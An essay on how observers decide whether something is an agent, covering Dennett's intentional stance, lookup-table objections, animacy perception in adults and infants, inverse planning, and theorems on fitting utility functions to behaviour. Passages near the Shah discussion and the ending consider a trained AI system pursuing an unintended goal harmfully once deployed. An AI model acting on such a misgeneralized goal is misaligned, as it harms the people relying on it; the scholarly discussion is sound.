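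A mouse that always turned left would leave a record that is even easier to compress, but it need not be pursuing anything. Compression shows that a pattern exists, but not that the pattern is one of beliefs and desires. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind, which seems right for the compression test alone. Finding an agent requires comparing the intentional description with competing descriptions, as a later Bayesian version of the stance does.

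### The Martians

Dennett's other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid, so anyone who applies it can predict the grid perfectly. Some arrangements of cells crawl across the grid, and mathematicians have proved that one could build a general-purpose computer from such pieces. It would take up about 10 trillion cells and could play chess. An observer could then predict the grid by working out White's best move, or by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. The first method is riskier, because stray cells might wreck the machine or the chess program might be poor, but it takes vastly less computation.

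Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything we do by tracking our particles, as an engineer predicts what a thermostat will do. They would have no use for the intentional stance. If being an agent means being usefully treated as one, we would seem to be agents for each other but not for the Martians.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have used quite different movements, or another broker could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same. A Martian who doesn't see what all these possible events have in common has missed a fact about the market, however accurate its predictions are.

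Dennett then imagines a prediction contest between the Martian and a human observer. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and the human hears her say that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian. A listener in Oxford objected that a Martian who also tracked the human's particles would have foreseen the human's prediction. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a lump of matter with so little information had produced a true statement about the car.

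Dennett later preferred an example with two black boxes joined by a wire. Pressing one button on the first box always lights a red lamp on the second, and pressing another always lights a green one, though the signals in the wire are different every time. The Martians could predict each flash but could not explain why the rule holds until they realised that one button makes the first box send true statements, the other makes it send false ones, and the second box checks them. This case is stronger because the Martians can see the regularity themselves but cannot explain it with their physics.

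In 1971, Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies" of someone trying to predict it. Ten years later he discouraged a radically observer-relative reading of this. Anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, he wrote, but how well it would work is "perfectly objective". His first answer about the lectern is hard to reconcile with this. It disqualified the lectern because we learn nothing new by taking the stance toward it, but the Martians would also learn nothing new by taking the stance toward us. His 1994 answer avoids the problem, since the number of different predictions that a few beliefs and desires support doesn't depend on what the observer already knows.

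Dennett also accepts a second kind of relativity. In *Real Patterns*, two observers, Brown and Jones, each work out what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behaviour well over the years and put their failures down to noise. Yet they disagree about particular cases, sometimes important ones, and neither can improve by borrowing from the other. Dennett holds that there may be no further fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. If so, the data would show that Ella is an agent without settling exactly what she wants.

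### Right behaviour, wrong insides

If successful prediction is all there is to being an agent, it cannot matter how a system produces its behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine meant to show that it does matter. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time a judge types a line, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine could reply sensibly to anything the judge typed for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He argues that the same method could run a robot, since an intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many different inputs.

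In 1983, Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no working brain. Radio links connect its nerves to a computer on Mars, which stores what a typical person would do after any history of stimulation and moves the body accordingly. Neighbours who took the intentional stance towards the body would predict its behaviour as well as they predict each other's. By Dennett's definition the body is a believer, though it seems wrong to say that it believes or wants anything.

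Block's machine would have to store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe, on his own figures of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour. Block answers the objection that such a machine could never exist by arguing that a claim about what intelligence is has to hold for every possible case, including impractical ones. In another of his examples, which needs no vast memory, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other, and copies each one's moves to the other board. Anyone predicting Jones's moves would do best to treat him as a grandmaster, until they found out where the moves came from.

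Dennett makes two main replies. The first is that merely possible cases don't matter. If a cow gave birth to an atom-for-atom copy of a shark, biologists wouldn't be much concerned with whether to call it a shark. Likewise, physicists don't worry about a conceivable magnet that attracts iron without the usual alignment of its atoms, because in our world the attraction and the alignment occur together. Dennett says that in our world only an intelligent, thinking agent will ever pass Block's conversational test.

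The second reply is that looking up an answer doesn't show that a system is mindless. A ship's navigator finds the position from tables that someone calculated in advance. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake composing his witticisms and memorised them for later, they would still have been his. Someone had to do the intelligent work, and it makes little difference when. If we inspected a machine that uses a giant table, we would have no doubt that there was an agent, though we might be unsure who it was.

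The first reply defends the stance well as a method. If only systems with a rich internal organisation can produce rich behaviour, the behaviour is excellent evidence of the organisation, and determining when that inference holds is a task for structural criteria. But Dennett also said that being predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer, and even a merely possible counterexample counts against a claim of that kind. Lookup tables are also practical for small tasks. A mouse that always goes to the cheese in a two-way choice could be running on a table with two entries.

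The second reply is a larger concession than it appears, because if the agent behind the table is the team that wrote it, the stance has correctly detected agency but attributed it to the wrong thing, which is a boundary error. The same problem is easier to settle for the puppet. If a person on Mars is working the controls, an agent is at work while the body moves, but the body isn't that agent, any more than a two-way radio is the person speaking through it. Block points out that the person at the other end of the radio hears the questions, whereas his machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began. Nothing in the conversation itself reveals this difference. But if the table is on its own, nobody is responding to what is happening now, so calling the programmers the agent means saying that they respond, perhaps years after their deaths, to questions they never heard.

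### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Rohin Shah, who largely agrees with Dennett about what people mean by "agent", raises a different objection. People who argue that advanced AI could be dangerous usually say that a system will do something new and harmful once deployed, because it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "it is an agent" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour, all the evidence for this comes from situations in which nothing terrible happened. Shah asks why the predictions should stay reliable in a situation unlike any of those, and the stance alone gives no reason to expect that. He thinks forecasting the system's behaviour there also requires something else, such as knowledge of its internal mechanism, evidence from trends, or an account of which kinds of solution training tends to produce.

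The definition of an agent could require that the intentional stance also predict the system's behaviour in new situations. But then nobody could establish that a system was an agent without first answering Shah's question.

Dennett says we can expect the intentional stance to work when we have grounds for assuming good design, and natural selection provides those grounds for animals. Visitors to a distant planet could predict its creatures' behaviour on this basis, because evolution would have fitted them to respond well to the more common events in their environment. We have no such reason to expect good responses to events that the creatures' ancestors never met, and predictions can then fail badly, as they do for a moth at a candle flame. Training supports the assumption of good design for an AI system in the same limited way. It favours behaviour that scored well on the training tasks.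 If two goals would have led to the same behaviour on all of those tasks, an observer cannot tell from past success which one the system will pursue when the goals require different behaviour.

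## How people recognise agents from motion

People often adopt the intentional stance without choosing to, although Dennett describes it as a strategy that an observer may choose. Most viewers who watch a few shapes move about on a screen will say what the shapes want. Psychologists have used such displays since the 1940s to find out which features of the motion produce this impression. Their results bear on every criterion for agency, because philosophers test criteria against intuitions that come partly from the same habit of perception.

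### Triangles that fight

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes a little between exposures. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. The experimenters asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living things, mostly people but in two cases birds. In a typical report, two men fight over a woman, who hides in a room until one of them lets her out.

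Another 36 women, told in advance to treat the shapes as people, agreed closely about the shapes' characters. All but one used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle. A further 44 saw the film backwards, and all but two again described human actions, although their stories varied much more. Both of these groups were told to treat the shapes as people, so only the results from the original 34 show that people see agents unprompted.

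The reports also show how viewers decide which shape is acting. When a triangle and the door move together in contact, that moment alone doesn't show which is pushing the other. Viewers always chose the triangle, whichever way the film ran. Heider and Simmel attribute this to the fact that the door never moves unless something is touching it, while the triangles and the disc keep moving by themselves. When one shape hits another, however, viewers take the one that moves first to be the attacker, so running the film backwards turns the attacker into the victim. If two shapes move in single file, the viewer has to rely on the rest of the story to tell whether the second is chasing the first, as a dog chases a rabbit, or following it, as a small rabbit follows a big one.

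The viewers' mistake is closer to a boundary error than to a false positive. People had arranged every movement in the film to stage a fight and a chase, so the viewers were right that the motion had purposes behind it. But they attributed those purposes to the cardboard, which has no goals, rather than to the people who arranged the movements.

### Wolves, sheep and arrowheads

Chasing is easier to measure than a more complex relationship such as a love triangle. Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl showed people a disc (the "wolf") pursuing another disc (the "sheep") among others that moved at random, and asked whether there was a chase. Viewers were worse at detecting the chase when the wolf strayed further from a direct path to the sheep.

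Van Buren, Gao and Scholl (2016), in *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy*, used the same kind of display to find out what the visual system treats as a possible agent. They compared separate discs with connected discs and concluded that people detect chasing between whole objects. In nature, a living part is rarely attached to a larger lifeless whole. So by default, the visual system treats the edge of an object as the edge of the agent. This works for mice but not for a robot arm bolted to a bench, or for a company.

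Gao and colleagues later made viewers see pursuit where there was none. In their "wolfpack" displays, arrowhead shapes wander at random, but each keeps turning to point at the same disc. Viewers see a pack stalking the disc, although the shapes approach it only by chance. Lee and McShea's formula would give each arrowhead a persistence of about 0.

Different cues can also pick out different agents in the same scene. In a 1997 study by Philippe Rochat and colleagues, one disc changed speed and direction unpredictably while another followed it at constant speed. Infants could distinguish this display from one in which the two discs made the same movements independently. In *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007) ask which disc the infants took to be alive. The fleeing disc moves irregularly and seems to move itself, while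 the pursuer could be a heat-seeking device. But only the pursuer keeps adjusting its path to reach something. Adults readily treat both as animate, so their concept of animacy must draw on at least two kinds of evidence.

### The needless jump

Experiments with infants separate these kinds of evidence better, because infants have had less time to learn which things tend to have goals. In the best-known design, from *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (György Gergely and colleagues, 1995), infants watched a small circle repeatedly reach a large circle by jumping over a rectangle between them. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the rectangle and showed two new events, one in which the small circle made the same jump over empty space and one in which it went straight to the large circle.

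Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. If they had learned only how the small circle moved, the straight path should have surprised them, because they had never seen it. If they had thought its goal was to reach the large circle, the jump should have surprised them, because it was now a pointless detour. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the jump. In a control condition, the rectangle stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump had never been necessary, and infants looked equally long at both events.

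Gergely and Gergely Csibra explain this by a principle of rational action, under which a goal explains an action if the action is the most efficient way available of reaching that goal, given the obstacles. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, calls interpreting events in this way the teleological stance. It resembles Dennett's intentional stance but attributes no beliefs or desires. The principle relates an action, a goal and a set of physical constraints, so someone who knows two of these can work out the third. Infants of 12 months seem to do this in each direction:

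- When a large ball followed a small one but had to go round a gap too narrow for it, they took catching the small ball to be the goal, though they never saw a catch. After the experimenters widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the large ball still went the long way round.
- When a ball jumped behind a screen, they inferred that there was something there to jump over. They looked longer if the experimenters removed the screen and there was nothing behind it.

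This test is stricter than plasticity. A circle that always makes a needless jump on its way to a target shows plasticity, because it reaches the target from various starting positions. But the infants in the control condition, who saw such a circle, formed no expectation about what it would do next. The marble in a bowl of syrup still passes the test, because it takes the shortest way down. An agent that pursues its goal badly, such as the mouse with the poor nose, may fail it.

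All of this evidence except the behaviour of adults rests on looking times, and Dunn and Bremner (2016) note that researchers dispute what these measure. Some think infants look longer at some sights just because they prefer them. The control condition is evidence against this, since infants who merely liked watching jumps would have looked longer at the jump there too. An imitation experiment that Csibra describes also supports the principle, without using looking times. Infants of 14 months saw an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most copied her if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself. In the second case, they could see why she had used her head and that they had no need to.

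### Which cues are enough

In 1990, David Premack proposed that infants treat anything self-propelled as intentional. But the circle in Gergely's control condition was self-propelled, and the infants attributed no goal to it. In a similar experiment with real objects, infants of six and a half months attributed goals to a person and a humanoid robot but not to a self-moving box. Csibra then had the box pass the obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and infants of six months attributed a goal to it. However, Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon found that infants of five and a half months interpreted a self-propelled box's approach to an object as goal-directed without this variation.

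Self-started motion is not necessary for recognising an agent either. In *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999), Csibra and colleagues showed infants of 9 and 12 months an object that entered from off screen and flew over a wall in an arc, like a thrown ball. The wall's height varied, and the object always just cleared it. When the experimenters removed the wall, the infants looked longer at the arc than at a straight path.

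Biro and colleagues showed 42 twelve-month-old infants a ball that another ball visibly knocked into flight, so it was clearly not moving itself. The infants still looked longer at the unnecessary arc. The effect was modest, and this experiment had no control group of its own. It is also unclear whether the infants attributed the goal to the ball or to whatever hit it. An adult who saw a ball clear walls of different heights each time something hit it would naturally conclude that whatever hit it had good aim. The infants may have thought so too, which would produce the same looking times.

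In a second experiment, Biro and colleagues showed 83 infants a ball rolling straight to a target with nothing in the way, which gave no sign of whether the ball had a goal. For half the infants, the ball moved as soon as another ball touched it. For the others, it waited half a second, so it seemed to set off by itself. The experimenters then showed the ball jumping over a new obstacle, bumping into the obstacle, or hopping over nothing. Infants who had seen the delay looked longest at the hop over nothing, and equally long at the jump and the bump. Those who had seen the ball move immediately looked about equally long at all three.

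The result for the delayed launch is hard to explain if infants took the ball's goal to be reaching the target, because they should then have expected it to jump. Biro and colleagues suggest that the goal might equally have been to get away from the ball that touched it, which it could do by stopping at the obstacle. They then ask whether each infant had settled on one of these goals or kept both open. For each infant, they subtracted the looking times for the jump and the bump separately from the looking time for the hop. The two differences were strongly correlated (r = 0.825), which they take to show that infants kept both goals open. But both differences include the same looking time for the hop, so their correlation would be 0.5 even if the three looking times were unrelated, provided they were equally variable. The reported correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

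Contingent response, in which something reacts to what another does, is enough to make infants treat an object as attending to its surroundings, but not enough to make them attribute a goal to it. Infants of 12 months will turn to follow the "gaze" of a non-human object if it has been responding to their own movements and sounds, and infants of 10 months do the same with a robot. But infants didn't attribute a goal to the circles in Gergely's control condition, although these also expanded and contracted in turn, as if in conversation. Beier and Carey (2013) argue that infants detect agents by one mechanism when something responds to them and by another, more sensitive to context, when they watch two other things interact.

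Efficient adjustment to obstacles is the only one of these cues that has led infants to attribute goals when the experimenters removed the others. The adjustment has to be efficient. In the control for the flying object, the height of the arc still varied with the position of the rectangle, but infants formed no expectation because the rectangle hung in the air and left the straight path clear.

Adults give more weight to the source of the motion, at least when judging whether something is alive. *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality* (2006) reports that a moving target looked less animate when a collision with a paddle seemed to have caused its motion. In the same study, judgements of animacy rose and fell with judgements of intentionality, so the difference between being alive and having a goal does not fully explain why infants can attribute goals to launched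 objects while adults see them as lifeless.

### Inverse planning

Researchers can also use efficiency to predict numerically what viewers will infer. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) model how an agent with a known goal would act, then invert the model to infer the goal from the action.

Their model treats the scene as a Markov decision process, with a small cost for every step until the agent reaches its goal. The value of an action is minus the total expected cost of getting to the goal after taking it. The agent usually takes the best action but sometimes errs:

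P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value)

where β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β rises it almost always takes the best action. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole path under each goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose that the mouse is in the middle of five squares, with cheese at the right end and water at the left. It can only move left or right, each move costs 1, β is 1, and the two goals are equally likely at first. If it wants the cheese, going right will cost 2 in total. Going left will cost 4, because it then has to come back. The probability that it goes right is therefore

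e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 0.88

If the agent wants the water, the probability that it goes right is 0.12. An observer should be 88% confident that it wants the cheese after one move to the right, and 98% confident after two.

If the second move is to the left, the evidence cancels out and the observer is back at 50%. But a person watching might well think the mouse had changed its mind. Baker and colleagues allow for this with a probability γ that the goal changes after each move. In the figures below, a change means the mouse picks again at random and may pick the same goal.

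| | Chance of cheese after right, right | Chance of cheese after right, left |
|---|---|---|
| Goal never changes (γ = 0) | 98% | 50% |
| Goal sometimes changes (γ = 0.25) | 96% | 33% |
| Only the last move counts (γ = 1) | 88% | 12% |

Baker and colleagues tested which version matches human judgement by showing 16 people 99 short animations of a dot moving through a 17-by-9 grid. The grid had three possible goals, A, B and C, and a wall that was sometimes solid and sometimes had a gap. Each animation stopped before the dot reached a goal, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

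The model with changing goals fitted best, with β at 2 and γ at 0.25. It did better than a model with a fixed goal, a model in which the dot could have a subgoal on the way, and the simple rule that the dot's goal is whatever it has just moved towards. It also reproduced viewers' inference from a path the dot did not take. When the wall was solid, viewers watching the dot go round it rated A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B, they rated B lower while the dot was still going round, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

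A γ of 0.25 is surprisingly high. Taken literally, it means that viewers expected each dot to choose a goal afresh about every four moves, on paths of up to sixteen, although the experimenters had told them that each dot was moving towards a goal. Viewers may instead have given less weight to the earlier moves, which would produce much the same ratings.

*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to goals that concern another agent, such as helping it climb a hill or preventing it from doing so. Like other forms of inverse reinforcement learning, the method assumes that there is an agent and infers only its goal. Baker and colleagues built the same assumption into their experiment by telling viewers that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species. They mention a possible extension that would infer whether something is an agent at all.

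### Physics or purpose?

Using a model to tell agents from objects requires a rival explanation in which nothing has a goal. Tianmin Shu, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues supplied one by combining inverse planning with a physics simulator. In their displays, shapes can push, carry and collide with one another, and the model tests whether forces alone or forces together with goals better explain the motion. It predicted viewers' judgements better than models that used only motion cues.

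The flying ball shows how such a comparison works. Suppose a ball thrown without aim has a 20% chance of just clearing a wall of unknown height, while a ball controlled by an agent has a 90% chance. An observer who is 10% confident that an agent is in control, and then sees the ball just clear three walls of different heights, should multiply the odds of an agent being in control by 4.5 for each wall. This raises the observer's confidence to about 91%. The calculation doesn't show whether the agent is the ball or someone throwing it, unless the observer includes these as separate hypotheses.

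On this approach, neither the falling stone nor the marble in a bowl counts as having a goal, because mechanics predicts their motion in more detail than a goal would. This is an advantage over persistence and plasticity, which include no competing explanation of the marble's apparent success. But the result depends on how much physics the observer knows. Orseau and colleagues also use inverse planning, to compare agents with devices in general.

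People do not seem to try a physical explanation first and turn to goals only when it fails. If infants did this, those who saw the ball launched directly in Biro and colleagues' second experiment should have expected it to hit the obstacle. They were no less surprised when it hit the obstacle than when it jumped.

### A detector that errs on the side of agents

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that natural selection has left people inclined to see agents where there are none, because mistaking a boulder for a bear is safer than mistaking a bear for a boulder. The psychologist Justin Barrett called the mechanism behind this tendency a hypersensitive agency detection device. Both used the idea to help explain why belief in gods and spirits is so widespread.

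The argument from unequal costs is sound as far as it goes. Say that running away for no reason costs 1, being caught by a predator costs 100, and running always works. An animal that hears a rustle should run if the probability p of a predator satisfies

100p > 1 − p

which is true whenever p is above 1/101, or about 1%. An animal following this rule will often run from the wind. But the rule also depends on how common predators are. If only one rustle in a thousand comes from a predator, running from all of them costs 999 in needless flights to save 100, and the animal does better to stay where it is.

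A more serious problem is that the argument concerns what the animal should do, not what it should believe. The animal can run while correctly judging that the noise was probably the wind. Even if missing a real agent does more harm than a false alarm, this would favour false beliefs about agents only if the animal could not act cautiously without them. People who buy fire insurance, for example, do not usually expect a fire.

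The experiments give the hypothesis mixed support. Heider and Simmel's film and the wolfpack displays show that people readily see agents in very simple motion, but these displays contain strong cues that a detector with an ordinary threshold might also respond to. Weak or ambiguous cues are a better test, and the infants responded to those cautiously. They attributed no goal to a self-propelled circle that jumped for no reason, and had no definite expectations about a ball that rolled straight to a target after being hit. A detector strongly biased towards seeing agents should have responded at least to the circle.

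In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, people searched a display for either a chase or objects of the same colour. Each additional object slowed the search for a chase twice as much as the search for matching colours, and the chase did not "pop out". This counts against an automatic alarm that notices predators quickly. People could still be biased towards seeing agents, since a slow detector may give many false alarms. Measuring that bias requires counting how often people report a chase when there isn't one.

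Bai, Weisman and colleagues (2025) report in *Chasing the supernatural* that people's perception of animacy from motion is related to their spiritual experiences. Guthrie and Barrett's account predicts such a link, but so would the reverse account, in which people who are used to looking for unseen agents become more likely to see them in moving discs.

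## Why any behaviour can be read as pursuing some goal

Someone watching a disc move can always find a goal that fits its movements. Every behaviour maximises some utility function, and the proof takes only a few lines. So maximising a utility function cannot serve as a criterion for agency without a restriction on which utility functions count.

### Two utility functions that always work

A deterministic policy fixes a single action for each history of observations. Call the policy π, and let a history h list everything the system observed and did. Then define

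U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise

A system that follows π scores 1 whatever its surroundings do. No policy can score more than 1, so π is optimal. Any policy that departs from π in a situation that might come up scores less.

If we ignore air resistance and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, a stone dropped from a 45-metre cliff is at 40 metres after one second, 25 after two and 0 after three. Treating each second's movement as the stone's action, U assigns 1 to this history and 0 to any in which the stone hovers, rises or falls too slowly, so the stone maximises U. It still does so if a ledge halfway down stops it, because the policy covers that case too and U assigns 1 to stopping there. Under the persistence criterion, a ledge was enough to show that the stone was not aiming for the ground, but no disturbance can count as evidence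 against a goal copied from the behaviour.

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses a utility function that adds 1 for every step on which the action matches the policy. The number of steps must be fixed, because otherwise behaviour that departs from the policy can score higher by lasting longer. If the count ended when the stone landed, an ordinary fall would score 3, but a stone that fell for a second, stopped for a second and then fell the remaining 40 metres would score 4.

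A utility function that is 0 whatever happens is simpler still, and it makes every policy optimal. Under it, the falling stone does as well as possible, and so would a stone that flew upwards. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had to deal with this because they look for a reward function that makes the observed behaviour optimal, and zero reward always qualifies. They suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms others by as much as possible. This rules out zero reward but not the copying function U, under which any departure from the observed behaviour loses all the utility.

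Neither utility function helps predict the stone's behaviour. The one that assigns zero to every outcome is compatible with anything the stone might do. The copying function matches the fall perfectly, but only because someone who already knew about the fall wrote it into the function, much as Dennett made up a belief and a desire to fit his lectern.

Random behaviour is slightly harder to fit. The mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8u + 0.2w, where u is the utility of going towards the cheese and w is the utility of going away. If u is greater than w, the mouse would do better by always going towards the cheese, and if w is greater, by always going away. Its behaviour is optimal only if u = w, in which case getting the cheese makes no difference to its utility.

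### Made-up environments

An observer who attributes goals to a system usually attributes beliefs as well, and many more readings are possible if those beliefs can be false. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, suppose that an observer knows a system's whole policy, including how it would respond to inputs it has never received. The observer then invents an environment that takes in the system's actions and returns observations. This environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, and at each step it may also produce a success signal that the system cannot see. If no other policy has a higher probability of producing at least one success, the system's policy is optimal for that environment, and the observer can consistently treat the system as a rational agent that believes it is in that environment and wants that success.

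Every policy, random or not, is optimal for some such environment. For example, if success never occurs in an environment, all policies tie at zero, so all are optimal. A stricter test is whether some such environment makes a policy the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy passes this test and that no other policy does.

The proof in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* constructs a test for each deterministic policy. The environment sends the system random inputs. Each step has a 3/4 chance of producing a success, up to and including the step at which the system first departs from the policy, and no success can occur after that. A system that always follows the policy is certain to succeed eventually. One that departs at the first step has a 0.75 chance of success, and one that departs at the third has a chance of 1 − (1/4)³, or about 0.98. Any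 probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4. If success were certain at the first step, the system could do anything afterwards, and the policy would no longer be the only optimal one.

The other half of the proof generalises the calculation for the mouse. A random policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is an average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as the average, so the random policy can't be the only optimal one.

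This test awkwardly ranks the stone above the mouse. We can interpret the stone as believing that the slightest departure from the laws of mechanics would permanently ruin its chances of reaching its goal, and this interpretation fits only what the stone actually does. No such interpretation exists for a mouse that goes for the cheese four times out of five. The test therefore detects whether behaviour is deterministic, whether or not the system is an agent.

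Allowing for the system's limitations changes the result but doesn't help to identify agents, because random behaviour can then be uniquely optimal for some goal. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. The driver wants the second exit but has no memory, so can't tell whether any exits have gone by. If the driver continues past each exit with probability p, the chance of leaving at the second is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2. Among drivers without memory, the one who flips a coin at each exit is therefore uniquely optimal. If the driver wants the fifth exit, the chance is p⁴(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.8. In the same way, the mouse's behaviour is uniquely optimal for an animal without memory whose goal is to approach the cheese on four trials and turn away on the fifth.

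Requiring that the attributed beliefs change sensibly as the system learns excludes the last of these silly readings, because a mouse with that aim would turn away after four approaches, but this one still approaches with probability 0.8. The requirement does not exclude the reading of the stone. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal among all policies for some environment, then after any step the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The observer gets the updated version by applying Bayes' rule to what the system has seen and done.

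Oddly, the update also requires the system to assume that it has not yet succeeded. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has already succeeded without knowing it. Action A would bring a second success if the system has already succeeded, and action B would bring a first success if it hasn't. Only B can affect whether the system ever succeeds, so an optimal system always takes B, as though it were certain that it had not yet succeeded.

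These results rule out detecting agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal, because the answer is always yes. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, who try to tell agents from devices by their behaviour. But a claim about a particular goal can still be false. A mouse that can smell the cheese and walks away from it every time is not maximising its chance of getting it. The theorems also do not show that all the readings that fit are equally good. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. They acknowledge that their framework cannot rank readings, and so leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others.

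### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that preferring the simplest reading of behaviour, the obvious approach, does not work for agents that make mistakes.

One model describes a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and must infer both R and p from it. Without further assumptions this is impossible, because for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs the policy.

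Take a mouse that goes to the cheese in daylight but away from it after dark. At least five pairs produce exactly this behaviour.

| What the mouse is rewarded for | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Getting the cheese | Well in daylight, badly in the dark |
| Avoiding the cheese | Badly in daylight, well in the dark |
| Nothing | It does the same whatever the reward |
| Doing whatever it in fact does | It always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
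| Doing anything except what it in fact does | It always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Most people would choose the first reading. The second reverses both the reward and the planner, so the two changes cancel out. The third amounts to denying that the mouse is an agent. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three readings degenerate.

They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the first reading is 1,000 bits long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward gives a program that produces the mouse's policy, and a few more instructions turn that policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If these additions take 20 bits, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,020 bits. The program for the second reading is similarly short, since it only adds a couple of minus signs to the first.

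Armstrong and Mindermann's result proves that the intended reading can't be much simpler than the others, but not that it is more complex. If it were even 20 bits simpler, a prior that halves with each extra bit would favour it by about a million to one. The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language that encodes the intended reading as the single digit 0, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language, a term with no settled definition.

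One conjecture is that for human beings the intended reading is the longer one, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. The policy alone does not contain this information. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account would have to specify how strong that bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, and a person may change their mind about it after hearing an argument. The conjecture is plausible for humans but less obviously true of a simple program with a known bug, whose intended reading might be no longer than its code.

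More observation doesn't help, because all five readings make identical predictions. Two related ambiguities are less serious. Doubling every reward, or adding 10 to each, doesn't change the agent's choices. Different goals can also produce the same behaviour in one environment, but observing the system in others can tell them apart. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows that if an agent's choices have a particular kind of randomness, observing it in sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant. This doesn't conflict with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it assumes that the way the agent turns rewards into actions is already known.

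Baker and colleagues made the same sort of assumption in their model of how people infer goals, where they took β, the agent's reliability, to be positive. Reversing the sign of both β and the values of the agent's actions leaves every probability in the model unchanged. Only the assumption therefore supports the conclusion that a mouse wants the cheese and usually chooses well, rather than that it wants to avoid the cheese and usually chooses badly.

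A helper that chose the wrong reading could do harm, for instance by taking the cheese away from a mouse that wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a goal requires "normative assumptions", assumptions about rewards or planning that no observation can supply. Since people often agree about each other's goals and errors, they must already share some. The infants who expected a circle to take the most efficient path to its target seem to have been using one of these assumptions.

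### Coherence and goal-directedness

Representation theorems appear to connect utility with rationality more firmly. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved one about a person's preferences between lotteries, such as a 50% chance of one outcome or the certainty of another. If these preferences satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the person does. The function is unique except for its unit and zero point, like a temperature scale.

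However, the theorem starts from preferences, whereas the observer of an unfamiliar system has only its behaviour. McGregor and colleagues point out that an observer must know the chooser's beliefs to infer its preferences from its choices, and must know its preferences to infer its beliefs. Their own theorem represents behaviour directly, but not uniquely, since the environments that single out the same policy may have very little in common.

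Coherence arguments give another reason to satisfy the axioms. Suppose a collector will pay a penny to swap a red stamp for a blue one, another to swap the blue for a green, and a third to swap the green for a red. After three swaps she has the stamp she started with and is three pence poorer. Some AI safety researchers have argued that a highly intelligent system could not be exploited in this way, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals in ways that could be dangerous.

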